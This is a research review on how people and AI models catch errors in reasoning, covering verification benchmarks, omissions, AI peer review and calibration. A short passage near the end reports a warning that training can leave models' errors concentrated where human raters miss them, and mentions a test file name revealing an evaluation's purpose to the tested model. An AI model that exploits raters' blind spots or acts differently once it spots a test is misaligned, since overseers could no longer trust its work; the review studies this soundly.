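A mismatch between training and use can also occur with natural errors. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a verifier trained on model-written solutions to easy and medium geometry problems raised accuracy on hard problems by only 3.3 percentage points over taking the most common answer. Verifiers also trained on solutions to hard problems raised it by 10.5 points. Developers who collect natural errors therefore still have to collect them from the kind of problem the checker will face.

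### Tests built from natural errors

To find out whether training on planted errors carries over to natural ones, researchers need tests that contain no planted errors. They can locate natural errors by paying experts to label a model's solutions, or by looking for mistakes that authors later corrected in their own work.

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) paid mathematicians to label errors in solutions written by AI models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. After the researchers removed unsuitable solutions, 200 remained, with 1,860 steps in total. The mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps and marked 780 as wrong. They used a strict standard, under which a step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or on a result that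 the solution had not justified.

Hard2Verify uses natural errors because its developers doubted that inserted ones, like those in the earlier test PRMBench, are representative. It also uses stronger solvers and harder problems than earlier tests, so a low score does not by itself show that a checker has trouble with natural errors. For example, one process reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, even though both tests use natural errors.

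The score, called balanced F1, combines the share of sound steps that a checker accepts, a, with its hit rate, h:

balanced F1 = 2ah / (a + h)

A checker that accepts every step gets a balanced F1 of 0, because its hit rate is 0. Llama 3.3 70B came close to this, with a balanced F1 of 18. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of sound steps but flagged only 10% of wrong ones. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 and a criterion of about 1.7, so the model could partly tell wrong steps from sound ones but hardly ever flagged anything. Pandit and colleagues found the same leniency in weaker checkers generally.

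*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, August 2026) reports the newest scores. With the original instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8 in October 2025. With the paper's own, more detailed instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus found 62.5% of the wrong steps and, judging by its published precision, wrongly flagged about 10% of the sound ones.

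MathErrataBench relies on authors' corrections instead. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence introduced it in the technical report *K2-Horizon* (November 2026). The researchers gathered 200 mathematics preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, and listed 717 issues, most of which they identified from changes the authors had made in later versions. In one preprint, a theorem states that an error shrinks with the fourth power of the step size, but the formula gives only the third power. The checker lists the problems it finds in each uncorrected paper, and another model judges which of the 717 issues it caught.

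| | Hard2Verify | MathErrataBench |
|---|---|---|
| Material | AI solutions to competition problems | Mathematics preprints |
| Source of the labels | Experts who checked every step | Mostly authors' later corrections |
| Penalty for false alarms | Yes | No |
| Date of newest scores | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Highest score | GPT-5.4: 83.9 | GPT-6 Astra: 77.4% |
| Second highest | Claude Opus 4.6: 73.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 54.1% |
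| Measure | Balanced F1 | Share of listed issues found |

GPT-6 Astra's lead on MathErrataBench is hard to interpret because the model reported about 15 issues per paper, against 2 to 7 for the other models, and the benchmark doesn't penalize false alarms. Its roughly 3,000 reports caught 555 of the listed issues. The rest could be false alarms or real errors that the authors never corrected. The same problem applies to the set of corrected mathematics papers in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), where checkers missed roughly 40% of the known errors even with eight attempts. An earlier test, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction.

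Researchers can also have experts review the errors an AI checker flags. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 of 316 errors (83%) that an AI checker had reported in published AI papers. As with DeepBugs, the number of errors the checker missed is unknown.

These scores don't show whether practice on planted errors transfers to natural ones, because the models differ in many ways and their developers rarely disclose how they trained them. A direct test would give one copy of a model checking practice on planted errors and another copy an equal amount on natural errors, then test both on the same set of natural errors.

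### Telling the explanations apart

If the copy trained on planted errors did worse, there would be at least three possible reasons. The planted errors might differ in kind from the natural ones. They might be the same kinds of error but appear in different places, as Wu and colleagues believe. Or the checker might have learned to spot traces of editing, such as a change of style or a later line that still uses the number that the edit replaced.

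If the mix of planted errors is wrong, a developer could rewrite the rules that plant them. If the errors are in the wrong places, the developer would first have to run the solver to find out where it tends to make mistakes. If editing leaves traces, the developer would need a better way of inserting errors, whatever their kind or location.

Editing traces are unlikely to explain the multiplication results. When the rules exactly reproduced a natural error after the same correct steps, the planted and natural versions were identical, because the test cut off everything after the error. Traces are a greater risk when a language model writes the errors. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the model's text often stated that it was making a mistake. A checker trained on such examples could do well by detecting those statements.

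To test whether a checker is picking up traces of editing, researchers could edit sound solutions with the same method but keep them correct, for instance by replacing a step with an equivalent one. A checker that flags these more often than unedited solutions is reacting to the editing. Researchers could also have the solver rewrite an entire flawed solution in its own words, keeping the error, and see whether the checker catches it less often.

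Sorting the errors by type would show whether the gap comes from the mix of types. If the checker catches natural errors of every type, such as carrying mistakes, as often as planted ones of the same type, the overall gap comes only from differences in how common each type is.

Testing whether an error's location matters requires a different experiment. Researchers could have a solver attempt each problem many times, find the steps it often gets wrong, and plant the same type of error at those steps and at steps it nearly always gets right. If location matters, a checker built from the same model as the solver will miss more errors at the difficult steps than at the easy ones. That difference should be smaller for a checker built from a model with different weaknesses. Four-digit multiplication would suit all of these experiments because researchers could label every step with a calculator.

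## Which errors stay hard for people and models

Checkers miss some types of error far more often than others, even when researchers plant all of them in similar text. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues recruited 800 people online and asked each to read one AI explanation. The explanation came with a picture and a short account of a social situation, and argued that the behaviour described was morally acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed a needed premise or step, added a contradiction, or made up a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. Each reader then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

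| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| With a fabrication | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 0.75 |

Readers did not know which type of error to expect, so all three d′ values use the same false-alarm rate, 15.5%. By d′, readers distinguished omissions from sound text half as well as they distinguished contradictions from it.

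People who missed an error trusted the explanation about as much as people who had read a sound one. In 27.5% of the explanations with an omission, the reader missed it and also either agreed strongly with the verdict or said they would trust the system. This happened about half as often with the other two types of error. Some of these readers may have noticed the gap and filled it in without objecting, since people often leave out steps that seem obvious. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the low detection rate.

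The researchers also varied how confident the wording was. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording ("definitely", "it is evident that"). These figures appear to include the sound explanations, because their average of 46% is close to the average for all four rows of the table (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed types (58%). Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Park and colleagues found that wording had the largest effect on omissions.

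### How the question changes what models find

In 2026, the researchers gave the same task to six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Detection rates ranged across models from 70% to 94% for contradictions, 50% to 88% for fabrications and 30% to 68% for omissions. The researchers then tried three ways of asking about errors. The d′ values in the table are calculated from their published rates.

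| Instruction to the model | Omissions caught | Sound explanations wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for errors in general | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Look for errors from a list of types | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Look for omissions in particular | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

Listing the types of error helped the model tell incomplete explanations from complete ones. Asking specifically about omissions mostly made it flag more explanations, complete or not. It caught another 11% of the omissions but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

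Asking the same model again helped much less. Over five attempts, the model caught every contradiction each time but found only 42% of omissions even once.

Omissions were also the most common error in the six models' unaltered explanations. GPT-5.2 counted the errors, and two people who reviewed a sample agreed with 92% of its judgements. But GPT-5.2 may well have undercounted omissions, because it tends to overlook them.

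### Noticing missing text

A reader can check for a contradiction by comparing two statements, and for a fabrication by comparing the text with its source. An omission leaves no statement to check, so the reader has to work out what the argument needs and then notice that it is missing.

Models have trouble noticing missing text even when they can see the complete original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines missing, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its list that was right. In June 2025, the best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 87 on poems and 95 on numbers, but only 31 on code, where no model scored above 40. When the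 researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the process by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. A deleted line leaves nothing for the model to relate to the rest of the text. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, which supports this explanation. But the marker also showed the models where to look, which would have helped a person too.

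These scores are old, and models from 2025 still lead the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. An ordinary file-comparison program finds every missing line in this task, but a person checking an argument has no complete copy to compare it with.

Later studies tested models without a complete copy. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had three older Qwen 2.5 models correct lists of acceptable answers to questions about word meanings. The largest caught 86% of the wrong answers added to the lists but restored only 37.5% of the right answers removed from them. It restored more than the smaller models did, partly because it suggested more additions overall, including an average of 5.5 unnecessary ones for each list that was already complete.

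Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, either deleted a necessary step from solutions to school mathematics problems or inserted a made-up fact. Four small models judged whether the answer followed, and passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest, a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of the solutions with a made-up fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of the intact ones. Its sensitivity (d′) was 1.51 for made-up facts and 0.38 for deleted steps.

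A judge can be right to accept a solution with a missing step. Madiraju points out that the judge may be able to infer the step from the rest. For example, a reader can follow a solution that goes from 3x = 12 to x = 4 without mentioning division. But a solution that divides both sides by x − 2 without considering x = 2 may miss a valid value of x. To test whether judges overlook harmful omissions, researchers would have to delete only steps whose absence leaves the conclusion unsupported.

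Madiraju also found that models object to an unsupported statement less often when they can use it in a calculation. One problem gave no prices. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it had no financial information and could not calculate a total. When the question instead added that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied by 14 and answered $42. Across four models, usable premises like this lowered the rate of objections by 8 to 30 percentage points. Nobody had told the models to reject facts introduced in the question, so accepting the price was reasonable. Still, a made-up number that fills a gap in an argument may be harder to catch than the fabrications in Park and colleagues' study, because the explanation there did not need them.

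### Turning an omission into a list of checks

In medicine, omissions can be dangerous and there is a full record to check against. Many doctors use AI programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether other AI models could catch errors in these notes. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one planted error, and scored eight designs of AI judge by how often they rated the flawed note below the intact one. Guessing would give 50%. The designs scored 79% to 94% when the error was an addition or alteration, but 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

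Rewording the instructions, taking votes and automatically optimizing the prompt changed how readily the judges flagged notes but did not make them usefully better at finding omissions. It worked better to have the model list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. The researchers built one version of this procedure as a series of separate checks, and an automatic search for better instructions produced another that did much the same in a single request.

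| | Notes with omissions flagged | Intact notes wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
| Single request | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

The two versions tell the notes apart about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they flag one. Both still miss most omissions. They also fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note.

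Doctors may not share this weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions in notes about as often as objective errors. Park and colleagues' readers did much worse on omissions than on other errors, but they were members of the public judging unfamiliar explanations. Physicians already know what a note should contain, which in effect serves as a checklist. If that explains the difference, experience helps people catch omissions in their own field but not much elsewhere.

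The same approach, which the COBPeer checklist also uses, should suit worked reasoning. But while a model can extract the facts of a consultation from its transcript, a proof has no similar record of what it needs. The checker has to write that list, for example by noting every condition in the problem, every case the argument must cover and the support for each claim.

### A hundred errors in psychology papers

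Research papers are a harder test, because one error may be hidden among thousands of correct statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had current models and two commercial review services look for them. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors in June 2026. The worst, a service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

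The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the study's preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the favourable ones.

This result is limited evidence about omissions in general. Litvak began deleting text to make the test harder after his first set of errors proved too easy. He does not report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so nobody can calculate a hit rate for them. A reviewer who always asked for the statement he deleted would also object to a large share of published papers, because they lack it too.

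Litvak did not measure false alarms either. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. The eleven systems in his ranking made 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Some of these comments may have identified errors that were already in the original papers, and some were probably wrong.

### When running code or looking things up helps

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues did check for false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026), which reports results for 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics and general problems such as a conflict between the methods and the results. Each type had subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant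 one might be an equation whose two sides have different units. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

The table gives hit rates for three systems, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning. GPT-5.5 had only detailed instructions. Claude Code, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, had similar instructions and could also run programs and download papers. Skepthical, which the researchers built, uses models from three companies and has to run its checks.

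| Planted error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% / 58% | 27% / 60% | 47% / 53% |
| Numbers | 80% / 91% | 91% / 87% | 80% / 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% / 91% | 71% / 71% | 74% / 78% |
| General problems | 73% / 84% | 56% / 76% | 82% / 84% |
| All | 61% / 81% | 61% / 73% | 71% / 77% |

Citation errors were the hardest to catch, especially in astrophysics. When a paper misquotes a result from another paper, its own text may look fine, so a reader may have to look up the source to find the error. Skepthical, which was required to look up sources, caught 20 percentage points more of the astrophysics citation errors than Claude Code, which could have looked them up but never did. In machine learning, looking up sources made no clear difference, apparently because the models could already recall more of the literature.

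Running code helped Claude Opus 4.7 find numerical and mathematical errors in astrophysics papers. As part of Claude Code, it caught 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors and 16 points more of the mathematical ones than it did alone with the same instructions. The gain was not significant in machine learning, where the papers had fewer calculations to check. The agent also needed explicit instructions to check for errors. When given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it ran no scripts on the astrophysics papers and caught 29% of their errors, whereas with the detailed instructions it wrote 21 scripts and caught 61%.

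More elaborate systems do not always catch more errors. Given a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, about the same as Skepthical. Two small models trained for reviewing caught less than 3% in either field. One had learned from about 79,000 human reviews, so imitating reviewers is evidently not enough to teach a model to find errors.

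Zubeldia and colleagues report false alarms as the share of a system's comments on unaltered papers that were clearly wrong. Calculating d′ would require the share of sound papers or passages that the system flagged, which they don't report. The share of clearly wrong comments was 3% in astrophysics and 4% in machine learning for Skepthical, and 3% and 13% for GPT-5.5 with the detailed instructions. Comments on mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems. AI models made most of these judgements, and Skepthical's own mathematics checker decided whether comments on mathematics were right, which could favour Skepthical.

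### Errors in logic and the value of pooling

Other tests of AI reviewers rank the types of error differently. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that review a paper in several steps. The best was OpenAIReview, a University of Chicago program that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. Using GPT-5.5, it caught 71.6% of the planted errors in June 2026.

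| Planted error | GPT-5.5 alone | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty logic | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change to a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |

The running summary helped most with errors that a reader can find only by comparing distant parts of a paper. It barely helped with small changes to formulas, which were the hardest type here. Zubeldia and colleagues' systems, however, found most mathematical errors. One possible reason for the difference is that Nguyen and colleagues turned off the models' extra reasoning, so the models could not work through the algebra before answering. Some of the changes may also have been harmless. The researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real, and the doubtful ones were mostly altered numbers and empirical claims. The score for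 faulty logic is probably based on very few errors, since every system's score for that type is a multiple of 10%.

Together, six models using OpenAIReview caught 83.3% of the errors, nearly 12 percentage points more than the best model alone. As in Litvak's test, the models missed partly different errors. Pooling findings therefore helps when one checker misses an error that another would notice. It helps much less with errors that all of them tend to miss, such as a deleted disclosure.

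Pooling checkers' findings also increases false alarms. If six checkers each wrongly flag 10% of sound solutions, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag 47% of sound solutions (1 − 0.9⁶). Neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues measured this increase. Nguyen and colleagues did study complaints from people who used OpenAIReview on their own or others' papers. Of 283 comments that users voted down, an AI judge attributed 39% to false alarms and another 17% to trivial criticisms.

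Small models have much more trouble with faulty logic. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to log the claims it had checked and the questions still open, and to use the log to decide what to read next. They tested it on 115 papers, each with one planted flaw in a finding, result or conclusion. The model reported 27% of the flaws, compared with 21% for the best competing system, which ran on a model about 50 times as large. The difference is about seven papers, so it may be due to chance.

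ProReviewer mostly missed inconsistent numbers and claims that reversed cause and effect. In other cases, it recorded the flaw in its log but left it out of the final review. A rule that every serious problem in the log must appear in the review might prevent these omissions, but better error-finding would not. ProReviewer's training rewarded complete, detailed reviews whose scores matched those of human reviewers. It did not reward finding planted errors, so the result is no evidence for or against practice with planted errors.

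### Wrong reasoning with a right answer

A student working out (−8) − (−5) writes that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. The answer is right, but the rule is wrong because it would also give −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, tested whether models could spot misconceptions behind right answers, using real explanations from a mathematics learning website. The errors occurred naturally, and experts had labelled them. Of nearly 21,000 responses, 343 combined a right answer with a misconception, and 61 of those were in the test set. In a June 2026 follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap*, they let the models say that an explanation was too brief to judge.

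| Study and model | Misconceptions caught | Sound reasoning misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| First study: T5, trained for the task | 57% | 5% |
| First study: Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 6% |
| Follow-up: BERT, trained for the task | 57% | 1% |
| Follow-up: Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 9% |
| Follow-up: Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 18% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 84% in the first study, and Gemma 4 scored 84% in the follow-up. Gemini scored lower in the follow-up partly because of the new option to label a misconception too unclear to judge, which it used for another 18% of them.

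T5 and BERT, two small models trained on this website's data, recognized wrong answers almost perfectly but missed over 40% of the misconceptions behind right ones. An analysis of which words influenced them suggests they had learned to treat a right answer as a sign of sound reasoning. That shortcut works for nearly all the training examples, because only 1.6% of responses had both a right answer and a misconception. Stronger models also rely on the answer to some extent. Gemini 3 Flash caught 93.5% of reasoning errors in AI-written solutions to competition problems when the final answer was wrong, but 83% when it was right.

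These misconceptions are so rare that even good checkers raise more false alarms than correct ones. Imran and Bulathwela estimate 4.3 false alarms per misconception caught for Gemini in the first study and about 8 for Gemma in the follow-up, but the two estimates seem to count false alarms differently. The follow-up includes only false alarms about students with right answers and sound reasoning. Counted that way, Gemini's rates in the first study imply at most about 2.7 per misconception caught.

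Giving Gemma a description of the expected method lowered its false alarms from 25.4% to 18.0% without changing how many misconceptions it caught, so its sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.6 to 1.9. Another remedy is to try the student's method on different numbers. Two questions accounted for 71% of the misconceptions with right answers, because a common wrong rule happened to work for the numbers in them. A teacher who also asks for (−5) − (−8) will expose the rule without having to interpret the student's explanation. Imran and Bulathwela had a model write such follow-up questions but have not yet tried them with students.

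The same test can expose a flawed general method in an AI solution, but not an invalid proof of a true statement, because every example will agree with the conclusion. To catch that error, the checker still has to read the argument and work out what each step establishes.

### What practice could add

None of these studies trained people to find the errors they missed. Practice seems most promising for flaws with a pattern that people might learn to recognize in new material, such as reversed cause and effect or a proof of the converse. Practice can't replace looking up a source or running a calculation. Earlier results also suggest that gains may be modest, since beginners in programming learned nothing from semantic errors they could not find, and trained reviewers at the BMJ still missed most of the major errors. For omissions, teaching people to write down what an argument needs before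 they read it might work better than showing them more examples of gaps.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that training could concentrate models' errors among those that raters miss. If so, even successful practice could lose its value as models change. In an invented example, a model's work contains 100 contradictions and 100 omissions, raters catch the same share of each type as Park and colleagues' readers did, and each round of training removes that share.

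| Rounds of training | Contradictions left | Omissions left | Share of remaining errors that raters catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 54% |
| 1 | 31 | 61 | 49% |
| 3 | 3 | 22 | 43% |

The work improves in this example, and only 25 of the 200 errors remain. But almost nine in ten of these are omissions, and raters are less likely to catch an error than they were at the start. A hit rate measured on the original errors would overstate how well raters now perform. Real training could also make omissions more common, if raters prefer an answer that leaves out a doubtful step to one that includes it.

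No experiment described here followed a model's errors through training to see whether this happens. Models often omit steps from their ordinary explanations, which fits the argument, but they may do so only to be brief. Practice on typical human mistakes would also not prepare a reviewer for the stranger errors that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Pooling might not help either, because models with similar training data may miss the same errors.

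If training leaves behind the errors that raters miss, practice material has to come from work that raters have already approved. Trainers could give experts far more time to check a sample of it, or use an AI checker to flag possible errors, as OpenAI did when it ran CriticGPT on answers that raters had called flawless. They could then use the errors they found in the next round of practice.

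## Overconfidence in people and models that check reasoning

A rater who misses an error but has doubts can ask someone else to check the solution, whereas one who feels certain will approve it, and nobody may check it again. The harm from missed errors therefore depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a checker's confidence matches how often the checker is right. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) describes people as well calibrated when their confidence closely matches what they can show on a test. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to AI judges, so about 80% of the answers that a judge scores at 0.8 should be correct.

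Suppose a rater judges 100 solutions and states a confidence for each verdict.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 |

This rater is well calibrated when unsure but overconfident when sure. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the verdicts. Here it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 7.5 percentage points.

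A well-calibrated checker can still miss every error. For example, if 2% of solutions are flawed, a rater who approves every solution with 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated. It is therefore important to know how confident checkers are about flawed solutions in particular.

### Readers who missed contradictions

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, studied people who fail to understand a text but believe they have understood it. In a preliminary experiment, 24 people read a 1,600-word text in which a late passage contradicted something the earlier text implied. Of these people, 92% said they were fairly or very certain they understood the passage.

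In the main experiment, the researchers told 94 students that the texts might contain contradictions and asked them to find any. Each student read three texts, two of which ended with a pair of contradictory sentences. One text described erratic changes in political opinions. In one version, the next sentence referred back to "this stability", as if the text had already mentioned it. In another, the next sentence presented stable opinions as a new conclusion. Half the students read only the final paragraph of each text, and the other half also read two introductory paragraphs before it.

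The percentages for missed contradictions come from the published counts. "Claimed to understand" means a rating of 3 or 4 on a four-point scale.

| Length and type of contradiction | Missed it | Missed it and claimed to understand |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, refers back | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph, new conclusion | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs, refers back | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, new conclusion | 62% | 51% |

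Across the four conditions, students rated their understanding highly in 68% of the readings where they missed the contradiction and 80% of those where they found it. A high rating was therefore only weak evidence that a student had caught the error. But the ratings covered the whole text, and a student can miss one contradiction and still understand the rest.

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar term. A phrase like "this stability" makes readers look for what it refers to, so they notice if it doesn't match the earlier text. But when a conclusion is presented as new, they add it to what they already know without this check. On this account, missing an error feels the same as reading a sound text. This may be why Park and colleagues' readers trusted flawed explanations more often when the flaw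 was an omission.

Before the test, an experimenter gave the students a little practice with planted errors by reading out a text containing two contradictions and explaining both. This did not prevent the illusion, but all the students had the practice, so it is unclear whether it helped.

### Learners with a chatbot that makes mistakes

A careful reader can find a contradiction in a short text by rereading it, but learners who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have to check other sources to find out that an answer is wrong. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learners do this. The researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could also use an online textbook and search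 engines. They could report problems with a button under each answer, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had on average about a 15% chance of reporting an error made by their chatbot. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. This large gap suggests that many learners believed the wrong answers, though some may have noticed errors without reporting them.

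Li and colleagues found that undetected errors also made learners less confident in their own ability (self-efficacy), although these learners trusted the chatbot too much.

Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Learners reported errors more often if they trusted the chatbot less. Women and people who knew less about statistics had larger drops in accuracy when they encountered errors. Stevens News reports that some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for someone who knows little about the subject or misunderstands it. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

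In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried two changes to the chatbot. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors involving logical fallacies, but learners did not consult other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it can make people more cautious without making them better calibrated.

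In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, a 2025 trial, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues found less harm from errors in mathematics tutoring. They randomly assigned 252 learners to receive either no feedback or feedback from a language model that was always accurate, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners answered the same questions before and after the lessons. Both the learners whose feedback was always accurate and those whose feedback was always wrong gained significantly more than those who received none.

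Steinbach and colleagues think that learners noticed the errors and so studied the feedback more closely. Learners did rate feedback with more errors as less accurate, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing inaccurate feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong were also more confused and spent longer on the problems than learners who got no feedback.

The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. A source that is always wrong may be easier to distrust than one that is sometimes right, and real chatbots are usually right. However, one group can reach significance and another miss it by chance, so this explanation is tentative.

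### Formats that people prefer

People may also trust a solution because of its layout. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* compared six formats for solutions written by GPT-5. Each of the 50 participants judged solutions to one problem in all six formats, and some of the solutions contained planted errors.

| Format | Preferred overall | False-alarm rate | Planted errors located | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 5) |
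|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

People's confidence most clearly exceeded their accuracy on solutions that begin with a plan. This format was the most popular overall and the one people most often chose as giving them confidence in a decision. They were almost as willing to rely on it as on plain step-by-step reasoning, but they located only 57% of its errors, compared with over 95% of the errors in step-by-step reasoning. A plan may make a solution look well organized without making its steps easier to check.

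The researchers also emphasize that preferred formats led to more false alarms. But there were only 50 participants, and each saw some formats with an error and some without, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about 2 false alarms in 26 judgements and 5 in 24. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

They report that participants highly trusted the formats they preferred but were not very willing to verify them. Participants rated whether they would check the reasoning before using it, so the ratings measure intention rather than behaviour. They also compared average trust between formats, which can't show whether individual participants were more confident when they were right.

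### Experts who doubted an AI's ratings

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate ten aspects of each of 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5. They first rated the videos alone. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of the scores were planted errors. The analysis included 26 of these errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score.

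The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which replace the lowest possible score with the highest or the reverse.

The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Keeping a rating is often the right response to a wrong suggestion, and only 17% of the revisions after planted errors moved towards the wrong score. Committing to their own ratings first may have protected the experts from the planted errors, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

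The experts may have lost some accuracy by keeping their own ratings when the AI was right. Their independent ratings agreed only moderately with each other, which was a reason to reconsider them. On scores without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the reference rating fell only from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. However, the researcher who set the reference ratings had also seen the AI's comments. The improvement was even smaller when measured against the experts' own consensus.

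One video on cell division placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them commented that they did not know enough about the subject to judge. A score alone would not have shown that doubt, so it may be worth letting raters say when they cannot judge.

### Teaching people when to be suspicious

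One way to reduce overconfidence is to teach people where a model usually fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out to explain why an earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues had not helped people answer questions more accurately with a language model's assistance. They used two measures to decide whether a group of problems is worth warning people about:

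coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

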